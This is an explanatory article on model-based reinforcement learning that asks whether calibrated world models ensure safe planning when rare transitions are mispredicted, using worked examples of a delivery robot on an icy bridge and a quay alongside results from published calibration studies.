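# Are calibrated world models enough for safe decisions when rare transitions are wrong?

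## What are world models, calibration and rare transitions?

A world model is a learned model that predicts the next state of an environment, or a probability distribution over next states, from the current state and an action. Engineers train these models on records of past behaviour and use the predictions to decide what a robot, a vehicle or a game-playing program should do next. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) credits an early version to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who gave a controller an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. People now use the term loosely. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) separates explicit world models, which users can query with a state and an action, from implicit ones, which hold predictive knowledge inside a network that can't be queried this way. Only explicit models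 have transition probabilities that users can check against events.

If a world model predicts a clear path where there is an obstacle, a robot that acts on its predictions may well take that path, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Towards Safe World Models*. One remedy is to calibrate the model, so that events it gives an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. But calibration is usually averaged over many predictions, and the most harmful mistakes may occur in situations that barely appear in the training data.

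### States, actions and value

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with making sequences of decisions to earn reward. In the standard set-up (Murphy 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*), the environment is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$. The agent then receives a reward $r$, a number that is negative when the step is penalized. One such step is called a transition. The world model $\hat{T}(s'|s,a)$ estimates the true probability of each next state, $T(s'|s,a)$, which the agent usually does not know.

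A policy $\pi$ is a rule that says which action to take in each state. To compare policies one adds up the rewards that follow from each, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. It keeps the sum finite when the task has no end, and Murphy also interprets it as an assumption that the interaction stops at the next step with probability $1-\gamma$. The value of a policy in a state is the expected $G$ when the agent starts there and follows the policy.

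Suppose a delivery robot stands in front of a heavy swing door. Getting through is worth 10. A push costs 1 and opens the door with probability 0.8; if the door stays shut, the robot is back where it was and can push again. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value $V$ of pushing until the door opens satisfies

$$V = -1 + 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times V,$$

so $V$ is about 8.5. Ringing for the porter always works but costs 2, which makes it worth 8, so the robot should push. Now give it a world model that puts the chance of the door opening at 0.6. The same sum comes out at about 7.8, and a planner (a procedure that compares actions or policies by their predicted results and picks the best) will ring the bell. The error costs half a point here. It would cost more if the stakes were higher.

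Most real robots receive camera images and sensor readings rather than the state itself. Current world models typically compress these inputs into a latent state, a short list of numbers from which the model predicts the next such list. This compression makes long predictions computationally feasible, but it can also discard important information.

### Two uses of a world model

The thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts planning methods by when they use the model. Decision-time planning uses it while the agent is acting, while background planning uses it between actions to improve the policy.

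The usual form of decision-time planning for robots is model predictive control, which runs in a loop:

1. Sample many candidate sequences of actions. In the simplest version, random shooting, they are just random.
2. Run each sequence through the world model, with each predicted state serving as the input to the next prediction.
3. Score the results, by adding up predicted rewards or by measuring how close the predicted states come to a goal.
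4. Execute the first action of the best sequence.
5. Observe the state that actually follows, and start again.

Planners can replace the first step with a better sampler, such as the cross-entropy method, which keeps the top-scoring sequences, fits a probability distribution to them and samples again from that distribution. The scoring step also varies. In the planners that *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (2026) considers, the user supplies a picture of the goal, the model encodes it as a latent state, and the score is the distance between that goal state and the predicted latent states.

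Fixing each candidate sequence of actions in advance can lower the reward, because the actions can't depend on what the robot sees along the way. In a small example from Murphy, the best fixed sequence earns 20 on average, while a planner that waits to see the result of the first action can guarantee 30. Replanning after every step recovers part of the difference.

PlaNet and MuZero are well-known older planners of this type, though MuZero searches a tree of actions instead of sampling whole sequences. Current ones include TD-MPC2, which controls many different simulated bodies with one model, and Meta's V-JEPA 2, a large video-trained model that Zidan and colleagues list for robotic planning. In *AdaJEPA*, Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) change the fifth step by using each newly observed transition to update the world model before replanning, sometimes with a single gradient step. They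 do this because a frozen model's predictions can go wrong when test conditions differ from training conditions, causing planning to fail.

The second use is to train a policy on imagined experience. The policy acts inside the model, which predicts what follows, and training adjusts the policy using the predicted rewards. Oh reserves the word "trajectory" for a sequence of real transitions and "rollout" for an imagined one. The best-known current example is Dreamer 4. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that it was the first agent to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft from recorded data alone, without practice in the game. World-VLA-Loop applies the same idea to robots, refining a policy that turns images and instructions into movements inside a model that predicts video frames and a yes-or-no reward. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting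 with the World through Video* (2026), World-VLA-Loop also feeds the updated policy's rollouts back into the model, because a fixed simulator fails most often on states that a changed policy visits.

*Physical AI* (2026) notes that a bad prediction during planning affects the next action, while one during imagined training passes into the policy. The policy can then keep the model's biases even if it never queries the model again once in service. Some systems use the model for both purposes. *Second Thoughts* (2026) describes a method that trains a policy with a world model and uses the same model to determine when planning should intervene. In one controlled comparison, this gating raised mean success on precision manipulation to 53%, from 32% with ungated planning, so more planning is not automatically better.

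### Calibration and sharpness

Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, brought calibration into this setting. Let states, actions and next states $(S, A, S')$ come from some data distribution. For a discrete set of states, the model $\hat{T}$ is calibrated if

$$P\big(S' = s' \mid \hat{T}(s'|S,A) = p\big) = p$$

for every next state $s'$ and every probability $p$. In words: collect all the cases in which the model gave $s'$ a probability of, say, 0.8. In 80% of them, $s'$ should be what happened. When states are continuous the definition uses quantiles instead, so that the outcome falls below the model's predicted 90% quantile in 90% of cases, and likewise for every other level.

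The left-hand side conditions only on the predicted probability $p$, so it pools all cases that received the same $p$, however different their states and actions were. This is called average calibration. Predicted probabilities match observed frequencies over the data distribution as a whole, but not necessarily for any one state or group of states.

Calibration alone is a weak requirement, as Malik and colleagues say. Suppose 80% of pushes in a building open the door, but some doors almost always open and others almost never do. A model that predicts 0.8 for every door is calibrated over all the pushes, but it can't help a robot choose between two doors. The model lacks sharpness, which is how concentrated its predicted distributions are; a sharp model gives probabilities close to 0 or 1. Common measures of forecast quality, such as the Brier score (the squared difference between the predicted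 probability and the outcome), combine calibration and sharpness, so two models can get the same score with different mixtures of the two. Malik and colleagues argue that for planning it is much better to be calibrated than sharp.

Neural networks are seldom calibrated after training, but a simple correction can fix this. One trains the model on most of the data and holds out the rest as a calibration set. One then compares the model's probabilities with observed frequencies on the calibration set and fits a correcting function $R$ from $[0,1]$ to $[0,1]$. If events to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 happened only 70% of the time, $R$ maps 0.9 to about 0.7. The planner then uses the corrected probabilities. Malik and colleagues repeat the whole procedure each time the agent has collected new experience. Fitting $R$ doesn't require retraining the network, and with enough data the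 corrected probabilities become calibrated. But because the model's probability is the only input to $R$, the correction is the same for any two situations to which the model gave the same probability.

A reliability curve shows how well calibrated a model is. For binary events, it plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the fraction of such cases in which the event occurred on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model gives the diagonal. For continuous states, the curve compares chosen levels $p_1, \dots, p_m$ with the fraction $\hat{p}_j$ of outcomes that fell at or below the model's $p_j$ quantile. The sum of the squared gaps, $\sum_j (\hat{p}_j - p_j)^2$, summarizes the miscalibration in one number. Malik and colleagues advise drawing the curve on a third set of data, separate from the training and calibration sets, because the correction fitted on the calibration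 set can overfit too. They also prove a theorem connecting calibration to correct estimates of a policy's value. Conformal prediction, which builds sets of possible outcomes from held-out errors, offers a different kind of guarantee.

### The bridge

The delivery robot now has to cross a river, by either a bridge or a detour. The detour always works but has a penalty of 10 for the time and battery it uses. The bridge has no penalty unless the robot falls, in which case the penalty is 1,000.

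The robot's log holds 100,000 crossings of the bridge, 100 of them on ice. The true chance of a fall is 1 in 10,000 when the bridge is dry and 1 in 2 when it is icy. The log marks which crossings were icy, but a model trained on the log may not make good use of that information.

A transition on this bridge can be rare in several ways. A fall on a dry day is a rare outcome, an unlikely result of an action in a familiar state. The log has very many dry crossings, so the model can learn from them roughly how often falls happen. The icy bridge is a rare state because the training data seldom contain it, even though a fall is not unusual on ice. Other transitions are unseen, meaning that the log does not contain them at all. For example, the robot may never have crossed while the bridge was under water. A transition can also be missing because its outcome is so improbable that it has not yet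 occurred in a familiar state, so its absence from the log does not show that it is impossible.

These cases reflect a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty, aleatoric and epistemic. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) presents this distinction as important for applications with safety requirements. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment, and more data do not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce. *Machine Learning* (2025) describes epistemic uncertainty as mostly uncertainty about the model's parameters, which a larger training set would help estimate more precisely.

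Uncertainty about a fall on the dry bridge is mainly aleatoric, because even a perfect model could not predict which of the next 10,000 crossings will go wrong. On the icy bridge, the uncertainty comes partly from chance, since any one crossing may go either way, and partly from ignorance, since the model has only 100 examples from which to learn the odds. More icy crossings would reduce the ignorance. For the flooded bridge, the ignorance is nearly complete, because the log contains no information about the odds and any number the model produces is extrapolated from other conditions.

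The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty can move, because what counts as reducible depends heavily on how one defines knowledge, as *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) observes. If the robot has no ice sensor, the model cannot distinguish icy crossings from dry ones. Falls then appear to happen at random, at one low rate, and more crossings with the same sensors would not help the model predict which ones end in a fall. With the sensor, the model could learn to predict much of what had seemed random. Wang, Zhang and colleagues use the term "state aliasing" for the problem without the sensor, where an internal state fails to distinguish situations that may call for different actions.

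Coverage is how well the training data represent the states and actions that a policy will meet. A large data set can still have poor coverage. For example, a log may hold thousands of pictures of an icy bridge, taken from the bank, but few records of what happened when a robot drove onto it. The pictures do little to help a planner predict the crossing. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) argues that the false predictions of current world models are mainly a coverage problem, concentrated in regions of states and actions where data are sparse.

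Suppose engineers train a world model on the robot's log and recalibrate it on held-out crossings from the same log, so that its reliability curve lies on the diagonal. The bridge then ices over, and the planner has to compare it with the detour. Does average calibration protect the robot here? Wang, Zhang and colleagues surveyed work up to September 2026 and found experiments in which calibration affects planning, but they caution that this evidence does not establish calibration on rare hazards or on the plans a planner selects.

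## What does calibration guarantee a planner?

Calibration guarantees only that a planner correctly estimates the average value of a single fixed policy over the states that policy visits in the long run. Malik and colleagues proved this in 2019 as part of a broader argument that anyone who plans with a learned model should calibrate it first. Their result is correct, but a planner needs more than this guarantee.

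### The case for calibration

Malik and colleagues give two reasons to expect that calibration will help a planner.

A wrong transition probability gives the planner a wrong expected reward, so it may choose a worse action.

The other reason concerns exploration. If the model puts an action's chance of success at zero, the agent has no reason to try it, so it never collects the data that would correct the model. Many exploration methods choose the action whose reward has the highest upper confidence bound. If the model underestimates the best action's reward and its confidence interval is too narrow, that bound is too low and the agent doesn't choose the action.

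Their algorithm applies the held-out correction $R$ between training the world model and planning with it. In each round, the planner acts using the corrected model and adds the new transitions to the earlier ones. The engineers then split the pooled data again and refit both the model and $R$. For continuous states, $R$ corrects the model's quantiles. For example, if only 75% of held-out outcomes fell below the model's 90% quantile, $R$ maps 0.9 to 0.75, and the corrected 90% quantile is higher than the original.

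### Why the theorem holds

Let a robot follow one policy $\pi$ for a very long time. Under mild conditions, the share of time it spends in each state settles down to a fixed set of proportions $\sigma_\pi(s)$, called the stationary distribution. Malik and colleagues define the value of the whole policy as the average of the state values under these proportions:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_s \sigma_\pi(s)\, V(s).$$

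Calibration is also defined on the same distribution. A state is drawn from $\sigma_\pi$, the policy picks an action, and the true dynamics produce the next state. By the theorem, if the set of states is discrete and the model $\hat{T}$ is calibrated on these transitions, $V(\pi)$ is the same under $\hat{T}$ as under the true dynamics $T$.

The proof begins with a lemma about frequencies. Pick a next state $s'$ and sort all the cases by the probability $p$ that the model gave to $s'$. Calibration means that $s'$ occurred in a fraction $p$ of each group. Adding up the groups gives

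$$P(S'=s') = \sum_p p \cdot P\big(\hat{T}(s'|S,A)=p\big) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{T}(s'|S,A)\big].$$

The average predicted probability of $s'$ therefore equals its actual frequency. If a calibrated model assigns opening a probability of 0.9 in half of all door pushes and 0.7 in the other half, the door opens in 80% of all pushes.

Now the stationary distribution comes in. A robot whose state follows $\sigma_\pi$ will still follow $\sigma_\pi$ one step later, so the actual frequency of $s'$ is $\sigma_\pi(s')$. By the lemma, the model reproduces that frequency:

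$$\sum_{s,a} \sigma_\pi(s)\,\pi(a|s)\,\hat{T}(s'|s,a) = \sigma_\pi(s').$$

If many imagined robots start in states drawn from $\sigma_\pi$ and advance one step in the model, their states again follow $\sigma_\pi$, and the same holds after every later step. The imagined robots may move between states quite differently from the real one, but the proportion of them in each state stays the same.

If the reward depends only on the state, as it does in the proof, the expected reward at every step is then the same number $\bar{r}$, in the model and in the world. The discounted sum is

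$$\bar{r} + \gamma\bar{r} + \gamma^2\bar{r} + \dots = \frac{\bar{r}}{1-\gamma}.$$

This last identity is standard, and *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) explains it with the same intuition. For example, a policy that earns 2 per step on average has a value of 20 when $\gamma = 0.9$. The published proof of the theorem uses the calibrated model for a single transition and keeps the true values of the states that follow. The stationary-distribution argument extends the result to every step.

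### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem guarantees only one quantity for the policy, $\bar{r}/(1-\gamma)$, where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward. To check the theorem's main condition, engineers need transitions produced by that same policy. But they could then compute the same quantity without a world model, by averaging the logged rewards and dividing by $1-\gamma$. Engineers need a world model to evaluate actions and policies that nobody has tried yet, and the theorem offers no guarantee for these.

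Different policies visit states in different proportions, so a model calibrated for one policy may be miscalibrated for another. Planning changes the policy and can steer the agent towards the model's errors. Even the algorithm above does not meet the theorem's condition, because it pools transitions from every earlier version of the planner, and the mixture may not match the long-run behaviour of any one version.

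The theorem is also limited because it averages over states, so the model can overrate some states as long as it underrates others by enough to compensate. A planner that uses model predictive control needs to predict the next few steps from the robot's current state. In contrast, *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) bounds the gap between predicted and actual reward by the model's worst-case error in the region where the agent uses it.

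What calibration guarantees also depends on the form of the reward. Suppose that stopping is harmless from walking pace but damages the robot at full speed, so the penalty depends on both the state before the stop and the state after it. A calibrated model can predict the right number of stops overall but assign them to the wrong speeds, which gives the wrong average penalty.

Finally, the theorem applies to discrete states, and the quantile definition of calibration used for continuous states does not support the same conclusion. Suppose a forecaster predicts daily demand at two shops. For the small shop, the forecast is uniform from 0 to 20 units, while real demand is uniform from 0 to 10. For the large shop, the forecast is uniform from 0 to 200, while real demand is uniform from 100 to 200. Demand always falls in the lower half of the forecast range at the small shop and in the upper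 half at the large one, so the quantiles are perfectly calibrated when the two shops are pooled. For example, demand falls below the 90% quantile on all days at the small shop and on 80% of days at the large one, which averages to 90%. But the mean forecast is 55 units per shop, while the mean demand is 77.5.

### A calibrated model that ignores the action

An extreme case shows how little calibration guarantees about the choice of actions. A robot works on a quay. If it drives straight, it stays on the road. If it swerves, it always ends up in the water and is destroyed, and a replacement starts on the road one step later. Each step in the water has a penalty of 1,000, and steps on the road have none. The policy that produced the log picks actions at random and swerves on one in 99 of its steps on the road, so the robot, counting replacements, spends 1% of its time in the water.

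A world model that predicts 99% road and 1% water after every state and action is calibrated on the policy's transitions, because it always gives water a probability of 0.01 and 1% of next states are water. It also values the policy correctly. The average penalty is 10 per step, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the policy's value is −100 both in the model and on the quay.

Suppose a planner uses this model to choose between driving straight and swerving. It calculates an expected penalty of 10 at the next step for both actions, when the true figures are 0 and 1,000. The model's predictions for all later steps are also the same for both actions, so the planner has no basis for choosing the safe action over the fatal one. Recalibration would not help, since the model is already calibrated.

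Engineers would not deliberately build such a model, and normal training works against it. The usual loss functions reward sharpness as well as calibration, so a network with enough data on swerving would learn that swerving leads to different outcomes. But that protection comes from the training and the data, and a reliability curve cannot show whether it has worked, because the curve for the model that ignores actions lies exactly on the diagonal.

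A later extension has the same gap. van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, calibrate predictions of value instead of predictions of the next state. Their condition on a value predictor $v$ is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R + \gamma\, v(S') \mid v(S)\big].$$

The calibration condition of van der Laan and Kallus requires that, across all states to which $v$ assigns the same value, the immediate reward $R$ plus the discounted predicted value of the next state match that value on average. On the quay, a predictor that gives −100 to every state meets this condition, since $-10 + 0.9 \times (-100) = -100$, even though the true values are about −90 on the road and −1,081 in the water. Van der Laan and Kallus acknowledge that errors in individual states can average out in this way, and they call their condition "a minimal reliability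 requirement".

They also prove that the error in the values is at most the sum of a calibration error and a refinement error, multiplied by a factor that grows with the planning horizon and with any mismatch between the data and the states the policy later reaches. Correcting the output scale can remove the calibration error. The refinement error is the error that remains in the best predictor that sees only the original prediction. The constant predictor on the quay has no calibration error, so all of its error is refinement error. A better correcting function cannot reduce it, because the original prediction does not distinguish road from water.

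### What the 2019 experiments measured

Malik and colleagues tested their method on stock control, simulated robots and bandit problems. The stock-control test used sales of the 100 best-selling items of an Ecuadorian supermarket chain. A neural network trained on data from January 2014 to May 2016 forecast sales over the next five days, and the planner used it to order perishable goods for June to August 2016. Each day the planner sampled 5,000 random order sequences, estimated the reward of each from 300 simulated outcomes, and placed the first order in the best sequence. It lost one point for each unit that spoiled and one for each unit of demand the shop could not meet. They also compared the planner with a simple rule that kept stock at 1.5 times expected demand.

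| | Calibrated | Uncalibrated | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units shipped | 332,150 | 319,692 | 338,011 |
| Units wasted | 7,466 (2.2%) | 3,148 (1.0%) | 13,699 (4.1%) |
| Units out of stock | 9,327 (2.8%) | 17,358 (5.4%) | 11,817 (3.5%) |
| Reward | −16,793 | −20,506 | −25,516 |

Malik and colleagues report that calibration improved reward by 14%, although the totals in their table imply 18%. Calibration nearly halved the shortages but more than doubled the waste. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the two are weighted, and the reward weights them equally. With the same orders, the uncalibrated planner would have earned the higher reward if each wasted unit had cost more than about 1.9 times as much as a missed sale. A planner optimizing for that cost would have ordered differently, but the example shows that a single reward figure can hide an increase in one kind of error,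 which matters when that error is far worse than the other.

This test was also easier than most planning problems because the shop's orders did not affect the demand that the network forecast. Changing the ordering policy therefore did not change the distribution of demand, so the experiment did not test the theorem's hardest condition.

In the robot tests, actions do affect what comes next. Malik and colleagues added a recalibration layer to a version of PETS, a planner that uses an ensemble of neural networks as its world model, and refitted the layer after every trial. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the calibrated planner came close to the best known reward after about 180,000 time steps, half as many as the previous leading method needed. It did at least as well as the uncalibrated version on two other control tasks. The plots show the maximum reward obtained so far,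 averaged over ten trials. These curves can never go down, so they would not show if a planner occasionally failed badly between good runs.

In the bandit tests, the agent sees a description of a situation, picks one of several options and receives a reward. Its choice does not affect the next situation. Calibration made no real difference on two synthetic data sets, one of which the algorithm's linear model fitted exactly, but it helped on four real ones. Out of a possible 1,200, the reward rose from 208 to 604 on census data and from 558 to 678 on forest-cover data. The gain on a mushroom data set, from 1,429 to 1,676, was small relative to the variation between trials. The calibrated agent still stayed far below the optimum on the real data, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the limits of linear models.

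These results support the claim that calibration raises average reward on ordinary benchmarks. They provide no evidence about the icy bridge, because none of the tests measured how often rare disasters happened or included a hazard that was rare and very harmful.

Calibration is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for choosing actions well. Malik and colleagues note that when forecasts do not all come from the same family of distributions, recalibration can produce intervals that are calibrated but too wide to be useful. They also note that the method scales poorly to many dimensions, and in their experiments they corrected each component of the state separately. A model corrected this way can give calibrated forecasts of a robot's forward position and of its sideways position but misjudge how often the robot is far forward and far to the side at once, which may be where the quay ends.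 Malik and colleagues add that an uncalibrated model may serve a planner well if it ranks the actions correctly. For example, a model that overestimates the value of every action by 5 points still ranks the best action first.

They discuss safety only briefly, noting that if the planner's 90% interval for the next state lies inside a safe region but is miscalibrated, the agent is more likely to enter a failure state. This is a good argument against miscalibration, but even a calibrated 90% interval leaves out one outcome in ten on average over all cases, which is far too many when a fall carries a 1,000-point penalty.

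### What later work has added

Researchers soon applied the same idea to Bayesian optimization, a search for the lowest point of an unknown function in which each choice of where to look determines the next data. *Online Calibrated and Conformal Prediction Improves Bayesian Optimization* (2021) added a recalibration step to the search loop, using cross-validation because the data sets are small. *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* (2023) recalibrated online as the search shifted the data. The recalibrated searches found lower points on all four test functions, for instance 10.9 against 14.6 without recalibration on a ten-dimensional one, averaged over five runs. This is encouraging for agents whose choices shift the data, but the score is the best point found, so a terrible trial along the way doesn't affect it.

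*HopCast* (Shahid and Fleming, 2025) is the closest recent test in planning. Its system predicts the next state and corrects the prediction using errors from similar past situations, which makes forecasts many steps ahead better calibrated. On five simulated dynamical systems, its average calibration error was 0.046, against 0.075 for the best ensemble method. But when HopCast replaced the ensemble in PETS, rewards barely changed, at 7,170 against 7,100 on HalfCheetah and 181 against 183 on a pole-balancing task. The ensemble rewards were taken from the original 2018 work on PETS, not from new runs.

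Severe miscalibration may matter more. Moment matching, another way of carrying the ensemble's uncertainty forward, had an average calibration error of 0.68 on the dynamical systems and earned only 200 on HalfCheetah. On pole balancing, however, it scored 181, level with HopCast. Shahid and Fleming measured calibration on different systems from the control tasks, so we can't tell whether calibration caused the difference on HalfCheetah. The results are consistent with the idea that fixing bad calibration can help a lot on a difficult task, while improving decent calibration adds little to average reward. Like the 2019 experiments, this one did not measure rare failures.

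Theorists of safe reinforcement learning often assume a "calibrated" model too, but they mean something much stronger by the word. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, require that

$$|f(s,a,\bar{a}) - \mu(s,a,\bar{a})| \le \beta\, \sigma(s,a,\bar{a})$$

hold for all states and actions at once, and throughout learning, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $f$ is the true dynamics, $\mu$ the model's prediction, $\sigma$ its stated uncertainty, $\beta$ a scaling factor and $\bar{a}$ the action of an adversary who interferes with the agent. The model that ignores actions would fail this test unless its stated uncertainty was very large, because its prediction after a swerve is wrong. With an assumption of this strength, Ganguly and colleagues can prove that the average violation of a safety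 constraint shrinks towards zero as the agent learns.

Ganguly and colleagues note that a neural network's one-step predictions can be recalibrated, citing a method from Malik and colleagues. That method provides average calibration, which does not imply that their inequality holds for any particular state. Their work extends *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curi, Bogunovic and Krause, 2021), which took a similar approach by searching for one parameter value that minimized an ensemble's calibration error. One parameter fitted to an average error cannot ensure that the bound holds in every state. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) is more open about the difficulty. It calls obtaining a provably well-calibrated dynamics model, especially when conditions shift, "a challenging open question", and uses an ensemble as a heuristic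 substitute.

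## How can a calibrated model be badly wrong in a rare state?

A model can be almost completely wrong about a rare state and still look calibrated on average, because the state accounts for so few cases. The icy bridge example shows this with simple numbers.

### Two models of the bridge

The log should contain about 10 falls on its 99,900 dry crossings and about 50 on its 100 icy ones. That makes about 60 falls in all, or 0.0006 per crossing.

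Suppose the world model cannot distinguish ice from dry ground. Its best forecast is then a fall probability of 0.0006 on every crossing. This pooled model is calibrated because it gives only one probability and falls happen at that rate. With a penalty of 1,000 for a fall, the model's expected penalty for crossing is 0.6. The detour has a penalty of 10, so the planner always crosses, even on ice, where the true expected penalty is 500.

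The model's estimate of its own average cost is correct. Always crossing really does cost 0.6 per trip. But a planner that took the detour only on ice would pay

$$0.999 \times 0.1 + 0.001 \times 10 \approx 0.11,$$

less than a fifth as much. It wouldn't need a precise estimate of the danger to do this. The detour is better whenever the chance of a fall exceeds 1%, so a model that put the risk on ice at 2% instead of 50% would still lead the planner to the right choice.

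Now suppose the model has an ice sensor and uses it, for instance to predict that the wheels will slip and the crossing will take longer. It has seen few icy crossings, though, and it keeps the dry-day fall probability of 0.0001. This dry-day model is not quite calibrated. The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which *Socrates Loss* (2026) defines by sorting predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ according to their stated probability. For an event such as a fall it is

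$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{freq}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $n$ is the number of predictions, $\text{conf}(B_m)$ the average stated probability in a bin and $\text{freq}(B_m)$ the fraction of its cases in which the event happened. Each gap counts in proportion to the number of cases in its bin. The dry-day model is wrong by about 0.5 on 0.1% of crossings, which adds only 0.0005 to the total.

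A model with that error would pass an ordinary audit. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) reports calibration errors from 0.001 to 0.038 for nine ways of combining predictions on two network-intrusion data sets and one of credit-card fraud. The dry-day model's error is lower than all of these, but any low forecast of a rare event gets a small calibration error. Even a model that gave falls a probability of zero on every crossing would score 0.0006. An auditor who counted falls would notice that the dry-day model predicts 10 where the log has 60, but the calibration error alone gives little reason to count them.

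Suppose the auditor notices the miscalibration and recalibrates the model. Recalibration raises the forecast from 0.0001 to 0.0006 on both dry and icy crossings. The dry-day model then makes the same fall forecasts as the pooled model, which are perfectly calibrated, and the planner still crosses the ice.

| | Model with the true risks | Pooled model | Dry-day model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated risk, dry | 0.0001 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 |
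| Stated risk, ice | 0.5 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.00035 | 0.00060 | 0.00060 |
| Choice on ice | detour | cross | cross |
| Average cost per trip | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, doesn't reveal the error either, because the icy and dry crossings share a bin. If the icy crossings had their own bin, its gap would be 0.5. But *Socrates Loss* leaves this measure out of its experiments because bins with few samples and rare events can make it unstable.

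### Why averages hide the error

The pooled model overestimates the risk by 0.0005 on 99.9% of crossings and underestimates it by 0.4994 on the other 0.1%. Weighted by frequency, the two errors cancel. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) describes the same effect in classifiers, where overconfidence in one region of the inputs can offset underconfidence in another, so that the reliability diagram looks fine. It adds that in language and vision these regions may not match any label or obvious grouping, whereas in the bridge example the ice is recorded.

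The Brier score does penalize both faulty models, but only by 0.00025, which is the squared error of about 0.25 on ice multiplied by ice's share of 0.001. That penalty is large relative to the best possible score of 0.00035, and engineers could see it if they had a better model for comparison. Without one, a score of 0.0006 looks excellent. A world model also predicts many other things, such as positions and images, and if engineers average the errors on all of them, the fall forecast has even less effect on the result.

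*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) splits the extra cost of acting on imperfect probabilities into a part from miscalibration and a part from grouping loss, which arises when a model gives the same probability to cases with different true risks. The paper derives bounds on the second part, which engineers can use to estimate whether recalibration will fix most of the problem or the model needs further training. On the bridge, crossing on ice costs 490 more than the detour, which adds 0.49 to the average cost of a trip. For both the dry-day model and the pooled one, all of this added cost comes from grouping loss, because recalibration changes none of their decisions.

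Wang and colleagues state in their survey that aggregate calibration does not guarantee calibration in rare safety-critical subgroups, and that an aggregate calibration error can hide severe overconfidence on rare hazardous states. They cite no experiment for either statement.

The first statement is about what calibration implies, so one counterexample, such as the bridge, proves it without an experiment. The survey gives no evidence about how often or how badly trained world models fail in this way.

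A pooled calibration figure can hide much larger local errors in a real system. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) examined a predictor that estimates early in a task whether a language-model agent will succeed. After a correction for base rates, the pooled calibration gaps were 0.017 for predictions of success and 0.042 for predictions of failure, but three combinations of target and prediction type had gaps between 0.105 and 0.142. The audit covers only one predictor, on a related problem that does not involve physical hazards.

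### What scores cannot reveal about extremes

Averaged scores give rare states little weight, and a better score does not always exist. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved this for some properties of extreme outcomes in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*.

Statisticians call a property of a distribution elicitable if some scoring function makes the true value of that property the unique best report on average. The mean is elicitable, because reporting it minimizes the expected squared error. Brehmer and Strokorb consider what they call max-functionals, which are properties $T$ that satisfy

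$$T(\lambda F_1 + (1-\lambda)F_0) = \max\big(T(F_0), T(F_1)\big)$$

for any two distributions $F_0$ and $F_1$ and any mixing weight $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1. The worst possible loss is an example. If dry crossings can cost at most 100 and icy ones 1,000, the worst loss over all crossings is 1,000, however rare the ice. The rate at which the probability of ever larger losses dies away is another example.

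The first result is that no max-functional is elicitable unless it is constant. Suppose a score could elicit the worst loss, and compare reporting 100 with reporting 1,000 as the share of icy crossings rises from zero to one. When no crossings are icy, 100 gets the better expected score; when all are, 1,000 does. Expected scores change linearly with the share of icy crossings, so at some share in between the two reports must have the same expected score. But the true worst loss at that share is already 1,000, so reporting 1,000 should have the better expected score.

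One generally can't recover a max-functional from several elicitable quantities either. The variance, by contrast, isn't elicitable but can be computed from two quantities that are, the mean and the mean of the squares. Brehmer and Strokorb show that no finite list of elicitable quantities is enough to recover an unbounded max-functional, provided these quantities change continuously as distributions are mixed and meet some mild technical conditions.

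Their last result covers forecasts of whole distributions. A scoring rule is proper if nobody can improve their expected score by reporting something other than the true distribution. Write $\bar S(F,G)$ for the expected score of forecast $F$ when outcomes follow $G$, with lower scores better. If $F_\lambda$ is the forecast $\lambda F + (1-\lambda) G$, then for every proper scoring rule with finite expected scores

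$$\big|\bar S(F_\lambda, G) - \bar S(G,G)\big| \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\big(\bar S(G,F) - \bar S(F,F)\big).$$

The right-hand side goes to zero as $\lambda$ does. Suppose the worst real loss is 1,000, and a forecaster mixes in a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000,000. The forecast exaggerates the worst loss a thousandfold, but its expected score is worse by only about a millionth of the quantity in brackets.

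Leaving out a disaster that can happen is the more dangerous error. A similar calculation shows that a forecaster who reports $G$ when the truth is $F_\lambda$ loses at most $\lambda$ times the same bracketed expression. The logarithmic score is an exception because it can impose an infinite penalty when the forecast gave zero probability to an event that happens.

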